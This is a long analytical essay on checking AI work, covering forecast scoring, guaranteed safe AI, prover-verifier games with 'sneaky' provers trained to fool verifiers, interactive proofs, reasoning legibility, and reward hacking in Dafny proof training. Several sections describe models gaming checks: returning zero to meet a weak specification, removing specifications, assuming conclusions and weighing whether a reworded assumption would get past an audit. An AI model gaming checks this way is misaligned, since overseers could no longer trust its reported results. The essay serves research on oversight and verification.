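A forecast can be exact, such as a 70% chance that a certain bill becomes law by June, but nobody can check it before June. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

Scores over many forecasts are more informative than a score on one. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% scores 0.21 on average, while one who states 100% scores 0.30, so exaggerating makes the average score worse. Developers can use this score to train models on past events, provided the models have not already read about the outcomes.

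Some forecasting mistakes can be spotted immediately. If a model gives a 30% chance of rain on Saturday and a 20% chance of rain at any time that weekend, at least one figure is wrong. But consistent forecasts can still be useless. For example, a forecaster who answers every yes-or-no question with 50% never breaks the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

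Checks of scientific findings also cover only part of the claim. A program can rerun the analysis on the published data and confirm the reported average. This doesn't show whether the instruments worked or whether the researchers left out inconvenient measurements, and repeating the experiment may cost as much as the original.

Advice usually fails the first condition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. A simpler measure might track harm well in ordinary use but fail once a model optimizes against it.

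### Guarantees about the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues want certificates for AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model.

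For example, suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a greenhouse. Let x be the temperature minus the target, in degrees. In the world model, each minute the network changes x by an amount h that it chooses, and then the weather changes x by at most 1 degree in either direction. The specification requires x to stay between −3 and 3.

A suitable certificate is the narrower range from −2 to 2, together with a proof that the network keeps x + h between −1 and 1 whenever x is in that range. The weather can then move x no further than −2 or 2, so a greenhouse that starts in the range stays in it. Loop invariants in programs use the same reasoning.

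The obvious objection is that nobody can certify the world model itself. If a storm breaks a window and the temperature starts to shift by 2 degrees a minute, x can leave the range at once, and the certificate guarantees nothing after that. The real world may also be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give three replies.

The guarantee can account for uncertainty. If the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but a strong guarantee over a long period requires a very small ε. Even with ε at one in a million per minute, the formula guarantees a year of safety in the greenhouse with a probability of only about 59%. The value of ε also has to come from evidence, since no proof can supply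 it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But that ability might exist only inside a neural network that no expert can inspect. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. They propose allowing for a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety under each one, just as the greenhouse example requires safety in all weather that changes the temperature by up to 1 degree a minute.

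Their last reply, the strongest of the three, is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. An engineer can then question the limit of 1 degree, or install an alarm that sounds when the weather exceeds it. This is a good reason to build such models, but the guarantee is only as strong as the stated assumptions.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic raises a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will ever outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so there will still be risky systems that verified code can't replace. This objection is strongest against proposals to replace neural networks with verified programs. The greenhouse certificate doesn't require replacing the network, but proving anything comparable about a large language model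 is far beyond current methods.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 in its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple originally directed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its plan to develop specialized AI systems because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

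In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan from May 2026, the current director, Nora Ammann, reports that the £18 million for that work now funds tools for AI agents and people to write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind mathematical safety checks, which was one of the programme's original aims. The programme will finish at the end of 2027. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids.

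These changes move the programme towards software, where people can write exact specifications and need to model much less of the world. Ammann still lists power grids and medical devices for later. For models of the climate or epidemics, Ammann expects that the tools may have to check for consistency instead of correctness.

### Is checking generally easier than doing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Leike's strategy therefore has AI systems do most of the research on making AI safe, while people concentrate on evaluating it. Leike's examples are SAT solving, sport (spectators can see who is winning) and smartphones (they are much easier to compare than to build).

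Of Leike's examples, academic research is closest to the work he wants to delegate. He estimates that a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes its authors over 1,000 hours and its reviewers about 12 hours in total. Two committees judging the same papers agree on 77% of decisions, but this is limited evidence that the reviews are reliable. The conference rejects about three papers in four, so two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct.

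John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that checking is easy in general. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* treats this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, because delegating work is safe only if one can recognize good work. Wentworth expects that research into almost any of the ordinary goods in his house would turn up faults he missed when buying it. Leike similarly concedes that buyers of nutritional supplements can't test the contents without a laboratory, and that many supplements don't contain what they should.

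Another objection, from mathematics, is that checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing it. The usual examples of easy checking come from NP, where the definition guarantees it, but other problems have no such guarantee. Anyone can write a program that halts on every input, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it does so. Certificates partly solve this problem. The author can attach a proof that the program halts, such as a quantity that shrinks on each pass through a loop, and the checker can reject any program without one. The checker will then reject some programs that do halt on every input, because no sound proof system can prove this for all of them.

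In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike wants models to help people evaluate work that they can't easily evaluate alone. His example is a large codebase, where confirming a bug that a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. The bug is a certificate that the code is faulty. But a list of confirmed bugs can't establish that no serious bug remains, which is what a user wants to know before running the code.

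A site like Instagram takes a team years to write, but in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei thinks that anyone can quickly tell whether it works properly. A few minutes of use will show that the photos load, but not that strangers can't read private messages.

Deliberate deception makes checking even harder. Leike accepts that a reviewer may miss a flaw that a malicious system has hidden, and that rewriting code may be easier than finding such a flaw in it. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal by Leike, sees this as the central problem, arguing that if people select research because it looks promising to reviewers, they also select research that fools them.

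The evidence favours Leike in optimization, in formal mathematics and for counterexamples like the Jacobian map, where a sound checker leaves no room for deception. It favours Wentworth when an answer claims that nothing is missing, for example that unproved code has no security flaws, that a model left out no contrary studies, or that a piece of advice has no hidden drawbacks. Research on AI safety includes both kinds of claim. A reviewer can rerun an experiment to check whether a method reduces a model's error rate, but can only read the argument for a proposal to control systems that nobody has built yet.

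## Can the checker be trained along with the model?

Nobody can write a program that reliably checks an argument in ordinary English, and training a model to satisfy a human or AI judge can teach it to make arguments look sound whether or not they are. A prover-verifier game tries to solve this problem by training both the model that writes the arguments (the prover) and the model that checks them (the verifier). Because the verifier is a trained model, it can be mistaken. When the prover finds a way to fool it, the verifier trains on that trick. Researchers hope that after enough rounds, only sound arguments will convince the verifier.

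Anil and colleagues introduced the game in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. The prover sees a question x and sends a message z, and the verifier then gives each answer a probability. If y is the correct answer, training tries to make these two averages as small as possible:

- Verifier's loss: the average of −log p(y | x, z)
- Prover's loss: the average of −log p(yes | x, z)

Here p is always the verifier's probability. Suppose the verifier puts 90% on "yes". The prover's loss is then 0.11, whatever the correct answer is. The verifier's loss is also 0.11 if the answer is "yes", but 2.30 if it is "no". The two players therefore cooperate when the answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

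### Why the verifier must commit first

The result of such a game depends on who chooses a strategy first and whether the players choose before or after they learn the question. A strategy here is a full set of network parameters, which determines how a player responds to every possible question. For each of the eight possible orders, Anil and colleagues asked whether the equilibria, where neither player can reduce its loss by changing strategy, are sound and complete ways of checking.

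| Order of events | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Sound and complete checking |
| Verifier, question, prover | Sound and complete checking |
| Both players at once, question | Sound and complete checking, or a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | Useless messages |
| Prover, question, verifier | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | Trivial verifier |
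| Question, verifier, prover | Trivial verifier |
| Question, both players at once | Trivial verifier |

In the last four orders, the verifier chooses its strategy after it receives the question. If the correct answer is "yes", it can adopt the rule "always say yes", which brings its loss to zero even though it hasn't learned to check anything.

A small game shows how the useless messages arise. A bit x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the prover argues for 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send "1" only when x is 1 and "0" only when x is 0, but it can send "2" in either case. If it commits to sending the true bit, the verifier will learn to rely on the message completely, and the prover's loss will be infinite whenever x is 0. If it always sends "2", the verifier can't guess x better than chance, and the prover's loss is only 0.69. A prover that commits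 first therefore does best by telling the verifier nothing. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of publishing so much rubbish that people can't tell what is true.

If the verifier commits first, it can adopt the rule "answer 1 only if the message is 1". The prover then does best by sending "1" whenever it can. More generally, a prover that chooses second will exploit any gap in the verifier's rule, which raises the verifier's loss, so the verifier does best with a rule that has no gap. The fixed checkers in earlier sections also commit first, since their code exists before anyone submits a proof. However, the theorem assumes that a sound and complete rule exists and that the verifier can adopt it. It doesn't show that such a rule exists for judging legal advice.

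When both players choose at once, they can get stuck with a prover that sends useless messages and a verifier that ignores them, because neither gains by changing alone. Anil and colleagues still used this version in their experiments, because working out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes too much computation. They updated the two networks in turn. For the bit game, they proved that this kind of training finds the right rule if the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

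### Finding a plus sign

The main experiment used 10-by-10-pixel images, each containing one small plus sign that was either red or blue. The prover received the whole image and sent the verifier a list of 32 numbers, always in support of the answer "blue". The verifier could look at only parts of the image, and the prover's message influenced which parts it looked at.

Training did not specify what the numbers should mean. After training, the prover's message directed the verifier to the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it pointed to the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected the claim.

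A verifier can reach high accuracy during training without checking anything, by relying on some accidental difference between the messages the prover sends for true and false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it, and they used an optimization program to adjust the numbers in the message directly, bringing the verifier's output as close to "yes" as possible.

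The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected all the false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimized messages. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a prover whose only goal was to help it, and that verifier rejected none of the false claims in either test. (The paper calls these figures both "precision" and "specificity". They must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.)

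The 99% comes from the best of four training runs, at the point when the verifier did best against optimized messages. The verifier's performance rose and fell throughout training, so stopping at another point could have produced a weaker one. Even if an optimizer finds no convincing false message, one may still exist.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

A programmer could easily write a checker for blue plus signs. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, which are harder to check by program. They wanted to improve legibility, which is how reliably a weaker reader, human or model, can tell whether a solution is correct.

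In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, OpenAI (2024) first trained a model only to get the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

The game was meant to prevent this. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used only about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Kirchner and colleagues gave each player its own half of the problems and alternated between two phases:

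1. **Train the verifier.** It sees correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. **Train the prover.** It receives a problem and an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write a correct solution that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover should write an incorrect one that the verifier scores highly.

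Both models go back to their starting parameters at the beginning of each round, so only the verifier's growing collection of examples carries over.

The prover's reward depends on V, the solution's score minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If V is positive, the reward is V when the solution suits the role and −V when it doesn't. For example, if a solution scores 0.6 above average, a helpful prover's reward is 0.6 if the solution is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. For a sneaky prover, these signs are reversed.

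In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then stated that 5 times 9 is 36. One from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and reached 75 with no arithmetic errors. A reader can catch the first mistake by checking the arithmetic but has to reread the question to catch the second.

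### What people could judge in 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 paid judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions were correct. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four judges who did no better than guessing, and collected 15,983 judgments.

Over the rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from derivations written by people. The helpful prover was also much better at mathematics than the original model, though its gain in accuracy was about half the gain from training for correctness alone.

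This is good evidence that readability for a small model can carry over to people, at least when the problems are easy and time is short. It doesn't show how well people would do with more time, or with solutions they couldn't have worked out themselves.

Some of the paper's other claims about people rest on an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. It had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice could have improved their performance in later rounds or fatigue could have worsened it. The study found that the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, a claim repeated in the paper's abstract. GPT-4's ratings give this finding some independent support. The average rating for short portions of the sneaky solutions rose, but at least one portion of each solution usually still rated very low, which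 suggests that the mistakes had become fewer and more isolated.

### How strong should the verifier be?

Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked similarly well, but training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. On the problem about Shawna's father, the prover trained with this weakest verifier wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful concepts" and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". The verifier was probably too weak to distinguish mathematics from text that vaguely resembled it.

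A verifier as large as the prover failed in a different way. The prover got many answers right, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They add that better training settings might have prevented both failures. The human judgments for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot.

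Kirchner and colleagues tested the trained verifiers by freezing them and training new provers only to deceive them, using three different rewards. Verifiers from later rounds usually took longer to fool. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of the attacks still worked until the fifth round against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

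Later verifiers also did better at picking a correct solution from a large set in which half were wrong. This test is demanding because the more wrong solutions there are, the more likely the verifier is to give one of them a high score.

### Two rewards that worked less well

The theory requires every solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. The reward described above breaks this condition, because a correct solution from a helpful prover can earn −1 while an incorrect one earns −0.6. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave a solution the verifier's score if it suited the role and a fixed −2 if it didn't.

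This version trained less well. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then score well by recognizing which prover wrote a solution, without learning to check the mathematics. Anil and colleagues worried about the same kind of tell. With the first reward, the styles also differed in the early rounds, but by the last round the small model could hardly tell them apart.

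The other alternative removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. This resembles ordinary training on human preferences, where a model learns to get high scores from another model that predicts people's ratings. The prover learned to make its solutions look correct, and eventually gave right answers less than 20% of the time while still being trained for high scores. Kirchner and colleagues then added its solutions to the verifier's training examples and started again.

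The collapse generally took longer to appear in later rounds. Medium-sized verifiers benefited most, and some withstood all 8,000 steps. But this protection did not always extend to provers trained with the other rewards. People also did not judge the solutions significantly better from round to round, although that finding too comes from the flawed pilot. Repeatedly patching a verifier can therefore delay this kind of cheating without making the solutions clearer to people.

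### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when its solutions also have to be easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points in the OpenAI experiment, where the helpful prover reached 60% and the model trained only for correctness reached 80%.

Kirchner and colleagues thought this might overstate the loss in accuracy, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to write up the result. Kim and Lee built a version of this, training a solver only for correct answers. A translator then turns the solver's rough work into a clear solution, and a learned verifier evaluates the translation.

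The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, in which case the verifier should reject it. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, then at equilibrium the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts exactly the correct solutions.

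The solver and translator were both Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The table gives the accuracy on 1,024 new grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation barely reduced accuracy, as expected, because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and a requirement to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the solver could reason at length before the translator began, while the prover in the ordinary game had to write its finished solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may have been another main cause of the gap.

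They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and the samples they print give some reason to doubt it. In one problem, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question is how many it lends in total. After eight rounds, the translations had become shorter. The faithful one gives 42 and 126 and then the answer 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky one gives the same two numbers and then the answer 126, so the missing addition is the only step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

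### How readable are reasoning models to weaker ones?

Many models now reason at length before answering, and their developers mostly train this reasoning to produce correct results. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 such models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent final answers. The Claude models' reasoning was more readable.

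*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures how useful such reasoning is to a weaker model. The researchers collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They took the texts that led to correct answers, cut each one off at many points, and asked two small models to continue from there. A text's transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy across these cutoff points. If a strong model skips steps that the small models can't fill in, they will get stuck and the score will be low.

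The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but ranked near the bottom for transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and transfer utility, which had a correlation of −0.39, but a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance among 12 models. Kimi K2, which was among the most accurate, had the highest transfer utility.

R1 and QwQ ranked third and fourth, although Jose had often found their reasoning illegible. The two studies may have used different versions of the models. Transfer utility also measures whether a text helps a small model reach the answer, not whether it reads well. A text can therefore be legible to one reader and not to another, which is a reason to test with people before using a small model in their place.

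Continuing someone's reasoning is also different from checking it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore had small models judge complete texts, some of which contained errors that the strong models had made or a larger model had inserted. In mathematics, when a small model called a text wrong, it was much more likely to be right if the text came from a model with high transfer utility (correlations of about 0.9). In logic, high transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but didn't help the small models catch more errors. In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for text length, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed.

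The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, was again hard to check. Roytburg and colleagues scored the checker from 0 to 1 by combining the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of errors it found. On GPT-OSS-120B's mathematical reasoning, the score was 0.83 for inserted errors but only 0.47 for the model's own. For Kimi K2, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. A checker that does well on inserted errors may therefore miss many of the errors a strong model makes on its own.

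The usual training methods barely reward improvement on this. Roytburg and colleagues also tested three reward models, which score outputs during training. When they compared only problems that all 12 models had solved, they found almost no relationship between the reward models' scores and transfer utility.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets trained models send messages back and forth, as in the interactive proofs described earlier. It compares several protocols, listed here with the largest class of problems each could handle if both sides played perfectly.

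| Protocol | Provers | Conversation | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Two, competing | One message | MA (like NP, but with a randomised checker) |
| Debate | Two, competing | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers | Two, questioned separately | Several rounds | NEXP (certificates may be exponentially long) |

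Using two provers makes it easier for the verifier to catch false answers, because the provers can agree on a strategy in advance but neither knows what the verifier is asking the other. Hammond and Adam-Day also designed versions in which the verifier learns nothing except the answer. These could stop a customer from copying a company's model by questioning it.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs have the same shape. They limited its network so that it couldn't solve the task alone. With one prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while the other protocols did not improve its accuracy. They attribute this to the task, which has a simple solution for a verifier that can ask questions. The verifier picks a point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other.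 If the prover can keep finding matches, the graphs probably have the same shape.

The second experiment is closer to practical use. GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met an English description. Half the programs were correct, and half contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, all the protocols did better than a verifier trained on its own. The neural interactive proofs with one or two provers gained most, about 11%.

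Part of this advantage may arise because the lone verifier used for comparison was badly trained. Training used only the cases where the verifier's verdict was correct. The lone verifier rejected most programs at first, so its correct verdicts were mostly rejections, and training on them made it reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones, it became much more accurate. The same change had little effect on the average accuracy of the conversations, so the gap must have narrowed.

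### The answer key

All these experiments need questions whose correct answers are already known. Without those answers, the verifier can't learn which solutions to score highly, and nobody can tell whether a sneaky solution is wrong. Self-proving models avoid this problem because a fixed checker judges their proofs, but someone has to write that checker.

People could supply the answers, but their mistakes would affect how both the verifier and the prover are trained. If a wrong solution persuades the person who labels it, the verifier learns to approve solutions like it, and the prover then earns rewards for writing more of them. The method would be least reliable on questions that people can't judge well, where they most need help.

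Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on problems without them. They did not test this, and they used only one set of mathematics problems. It may be true, especially if the model is trained on many different subjects. They also doubt that the method suits every task. People recognize a face easily, for example, but can't put into words how they know whose it is.

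Even a perfect answer key covers only final answers. If the final answer is right, a solution counts as correct even when it contains two errors that cancel out or skips the decisive step, like the library translation. The verifier learns to predict whether the answer is right, so careful reasoning earns a high score only if it helps with that prediction. The human judges had a stricter task because they were told to assess the solution itself and not just its answer.

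### Guarantees for players who never make a mistake

The theorems about these games describe an equilibrium, and nobody knows how to guarantee that training reaches one. Anil and colleagues warn that a system used before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. In OpenAI's experiment, training ended once the sneaky prover could no longer fool the verifier. This may mean that no convincing wrong solutions remained, or only that this prover had not found them in the time available, in which case a more capable model might find them quickly. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers of the same type as the helpful one, so a company would have to test its verifier again for each new generation of models.

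Anil and colleagues' theorem also depends on narrow assumptions about the strategies the players may use. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the theorem can fail when these assumptions are relaxed. The equilibria may then include unsound ways of checking and leave out sound ones.

Part of the difficulty is that the original losses are averages. If a verifier is wrong on one question in 10,000, its average loss can be tiny, even if the prover fools it on that question every time. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use the worst case. Let W(yes) be the verifier's highest probability of error on any question whose answer is "yes", and W(no) the same for "no". Their losses are:

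- Verifier: W(yes) + W(no)
- Prover: W(yes) − W(no)

So the prover tries to make the verifier reliable on every true claim and as wrong as possible on some false one. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, if a valid proof system exists and the verifier commits first, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. But a sample of programs isn't enough to calculate the worst case over all possible programs. In their experiments, they used ordinary training methods and estimated the worst case by counting the programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Most protocols reduced that number compared with the verifier alone.

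Zhang and colleagues distinguish guarantees that hold against every prover from guarantees about average error over a set of tasks. With a learned verifier, unlike with the fixed checker of a self-proving model, even soundness has to be measured, and the reliability of that measurement depends on the attacks people have tried.

The game also produces a model that is good at deceiving its judge. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's subtle mistakes to train models to find errors. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such training could also make models better at manipulating people. In OpenAI's main experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were one network given two instructions, so releasing the helpful prover would also mean releasing a model trained to write convincing wrong solutions.

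## Does training for certificates stop models from optimizing appearance?

A learned verifier makes mistakes, so a prover can earn reward by finding arguments that only look right. A fixed checker seems to remove that opportunity. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when the checker accepts its certificate and 0 when it doesn't. If the checker is sound, it never accepts a false answer, so the model's average reward is the probability that it gives a true answer with a valid certificate. Training can raise that average only by making the model give such answers more often.

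This reasoning is correct, but it assumes that the specification expresses the task people care about, that the checker has no faults, and that the certificate covers everything the user relies on. As the faulty matching checker in the first section illustrated, a failure in any of these assumptions matters more in training than in ordinary use, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior passes the check.

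### Returning zero

Tan encountered the problem with specifications. In the first experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to write the missing code for competition programming tasks with Dafny specifications. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. Programs that changed the specification or told Dafny to skip a proof received no reward. Over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

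Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks and found that many of the verified programs were very short. In the Cowbell Packing task, the specification required only `result >= 0`, and the model's entire program was `result := 0`. The program met the specification, so Dafny correctly verified it. This is specification hacking, which means passing a checker by exploiting a weak or altered specification instead of doing the intended task.

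Another task asked for the usable area of a farm. Its specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, a · b − a − b + 1, and the model called the helper. This program gives the right area, so it would satisfy a user. But it received full reward even though the model learned nothing about writing algorithms from it.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from such shortcuts. The reward also included partial credit for programs that merely compiled, so 58.1% is not the share of tasks solved.

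The training method helps explain why shortcuts spread quickly. It generates eight answers to the same task and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all eight fail or all eight pass, there is nothing to learn. For a task where each answer passes with probability p, and leaving partial credit aside, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This chance is about 8% for an honest task that a weak model solves 1% of the time, and about 94% for a badly specified task that it passes 30% of the time. The model therefore learns much more from the badly specified tasks.

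Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the problem, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Only 196 of the benchmark's 677 tasks from the same source passed the filter, although some of the others failed just because they were too easy. The filtered set, which included tasks from other sources, had 1,149 tasks. A model of the same size trained on this set reached an average reward of 24.7%, but its reward then fell back to 9.7%.

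A further experiment used a model with 30 billion parameters, which could make up to four attempts at each task and read Dafny's error messages between attempts. After training, it produced verified programs for 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4% before. Tan compares the 31.1% with the earlier 9.7%, which is a less fair comparison because the two figures come from different models and measure different things. Nearly all the trained model's successes came on the first attempt, so it had learned to write better programs but seldom repaired a failed one.

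### An audit that outranks the verifier

A model can also weaken a good specification or assume what it should prove. Ma and colleagues built their reward to make both unprofitable. It starts from Ω, the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that the model's program satisfies. When the model writes code, for example, postconditions have a weight of 1 and preconditions a weight of 0.5. If a task has two postconditions and one precondition, and the program fails one postcondition, then

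Ω = (1 · ½ + 0.5 · 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

The environment counts the obligations before the model begins, so the model can't improve its share by adding easy ones. A separate audit then compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. The score is Ω, with these adjustments:

- add 2 if the verifier accepts the program and the audit finds nothing wrong
- subtract 1 if the program fails the audit
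- subtract 3 if the program assumes something it should have proved

The table works this out for four submissions that the paper prints.

| Submission | Verifier accepts? | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, honest proof | Yes | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Partial proof | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Specification removed | Yes | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |
| Conclusion assumed | Yes | 1 − 1 − 3 | −3 |

The first three rows come from one task, in which the model had to add a proof to a method that collects the even numbers from an array. One attempt lacked an invariant and earned 0.6. The next was an almost empty program, which Dafny accepted because it contained nothing to prove. After the audit rejected that program, the model restored the original text, added the missing invariant and earned 3.

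The last row comes from an impossible task. Its specification required a whole number z with x < z² < y whenever y − x is greater than 2, but no square lies strictly between 4 and 8. The model identified the problem and inserted an assumption that made Dafny accept the program anyway. It then considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. No honest answer could have earned the bonus, so a reward based on Dafny's verdict alone would have reinforced only cheating. The audits of Lean benchmarks showed that such faulty tasks are common.

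A model that submits nothing scores −1.5. Ma and colleagues say this ranks submitting nothing above every dishonest attempt, but under their formula a model that alters the specification scores between −1 and 0, which is higher. The scoring still favours honest attempts, which never score below zero.

When trained with partial credit, the largest model improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks. With a reward of 1 for a sound, complete proof and 0 for anything else, it reached only 71.0%. Training it to imitate finished reference solutions lowered its score from 66.1% to 53.2%.

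At the start of training, the audit rejected between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, the rate fell almost to zero. Some of these rejections were for harmless mistakes, such as rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop in the even-numbers task. Ma and colleagues' main comparison of rewards has no version without the audit, so it doesn't show how much cheating the audit prevented.

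The audit can detect any change to the specification because the original is known. Its search for assumptions is weaker because it uses a list of forbidden constructs and will miss any that the designers left off. Neither check tests whether the original specification was worth proving. The program that returns zero for Cowbell Packing would score 3, because it doesn't change its specification and makes no assumptions.

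On SWE-Proof, the certificate covers a separate program, not the repair to the Python project. In the last evaluation of a model that had to supply both, 95 of 109 held-out issues had a valid proof, but only 79 had a repair that passed the project's own tests. At least 16 issues therefore had a valid proof but a failed repair. Training also rewarded the repairs, but it used tests to judge them because the proof did not cover them.

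### When the model writes the specification

The risk that a model optimizes appearance is greater if it chooses what to prove. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. When the reward depended only on whether Dafny accepted the result, the acceptance rate rose but the specifications got worse, because the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and kept trivial ones.

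Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference version. The model's specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and it must guarantee at least as much about the output. Dafny can check both conditions as logical implications. With this reward, the decline in quality stopped, but the acceptance rate was slightly lower.

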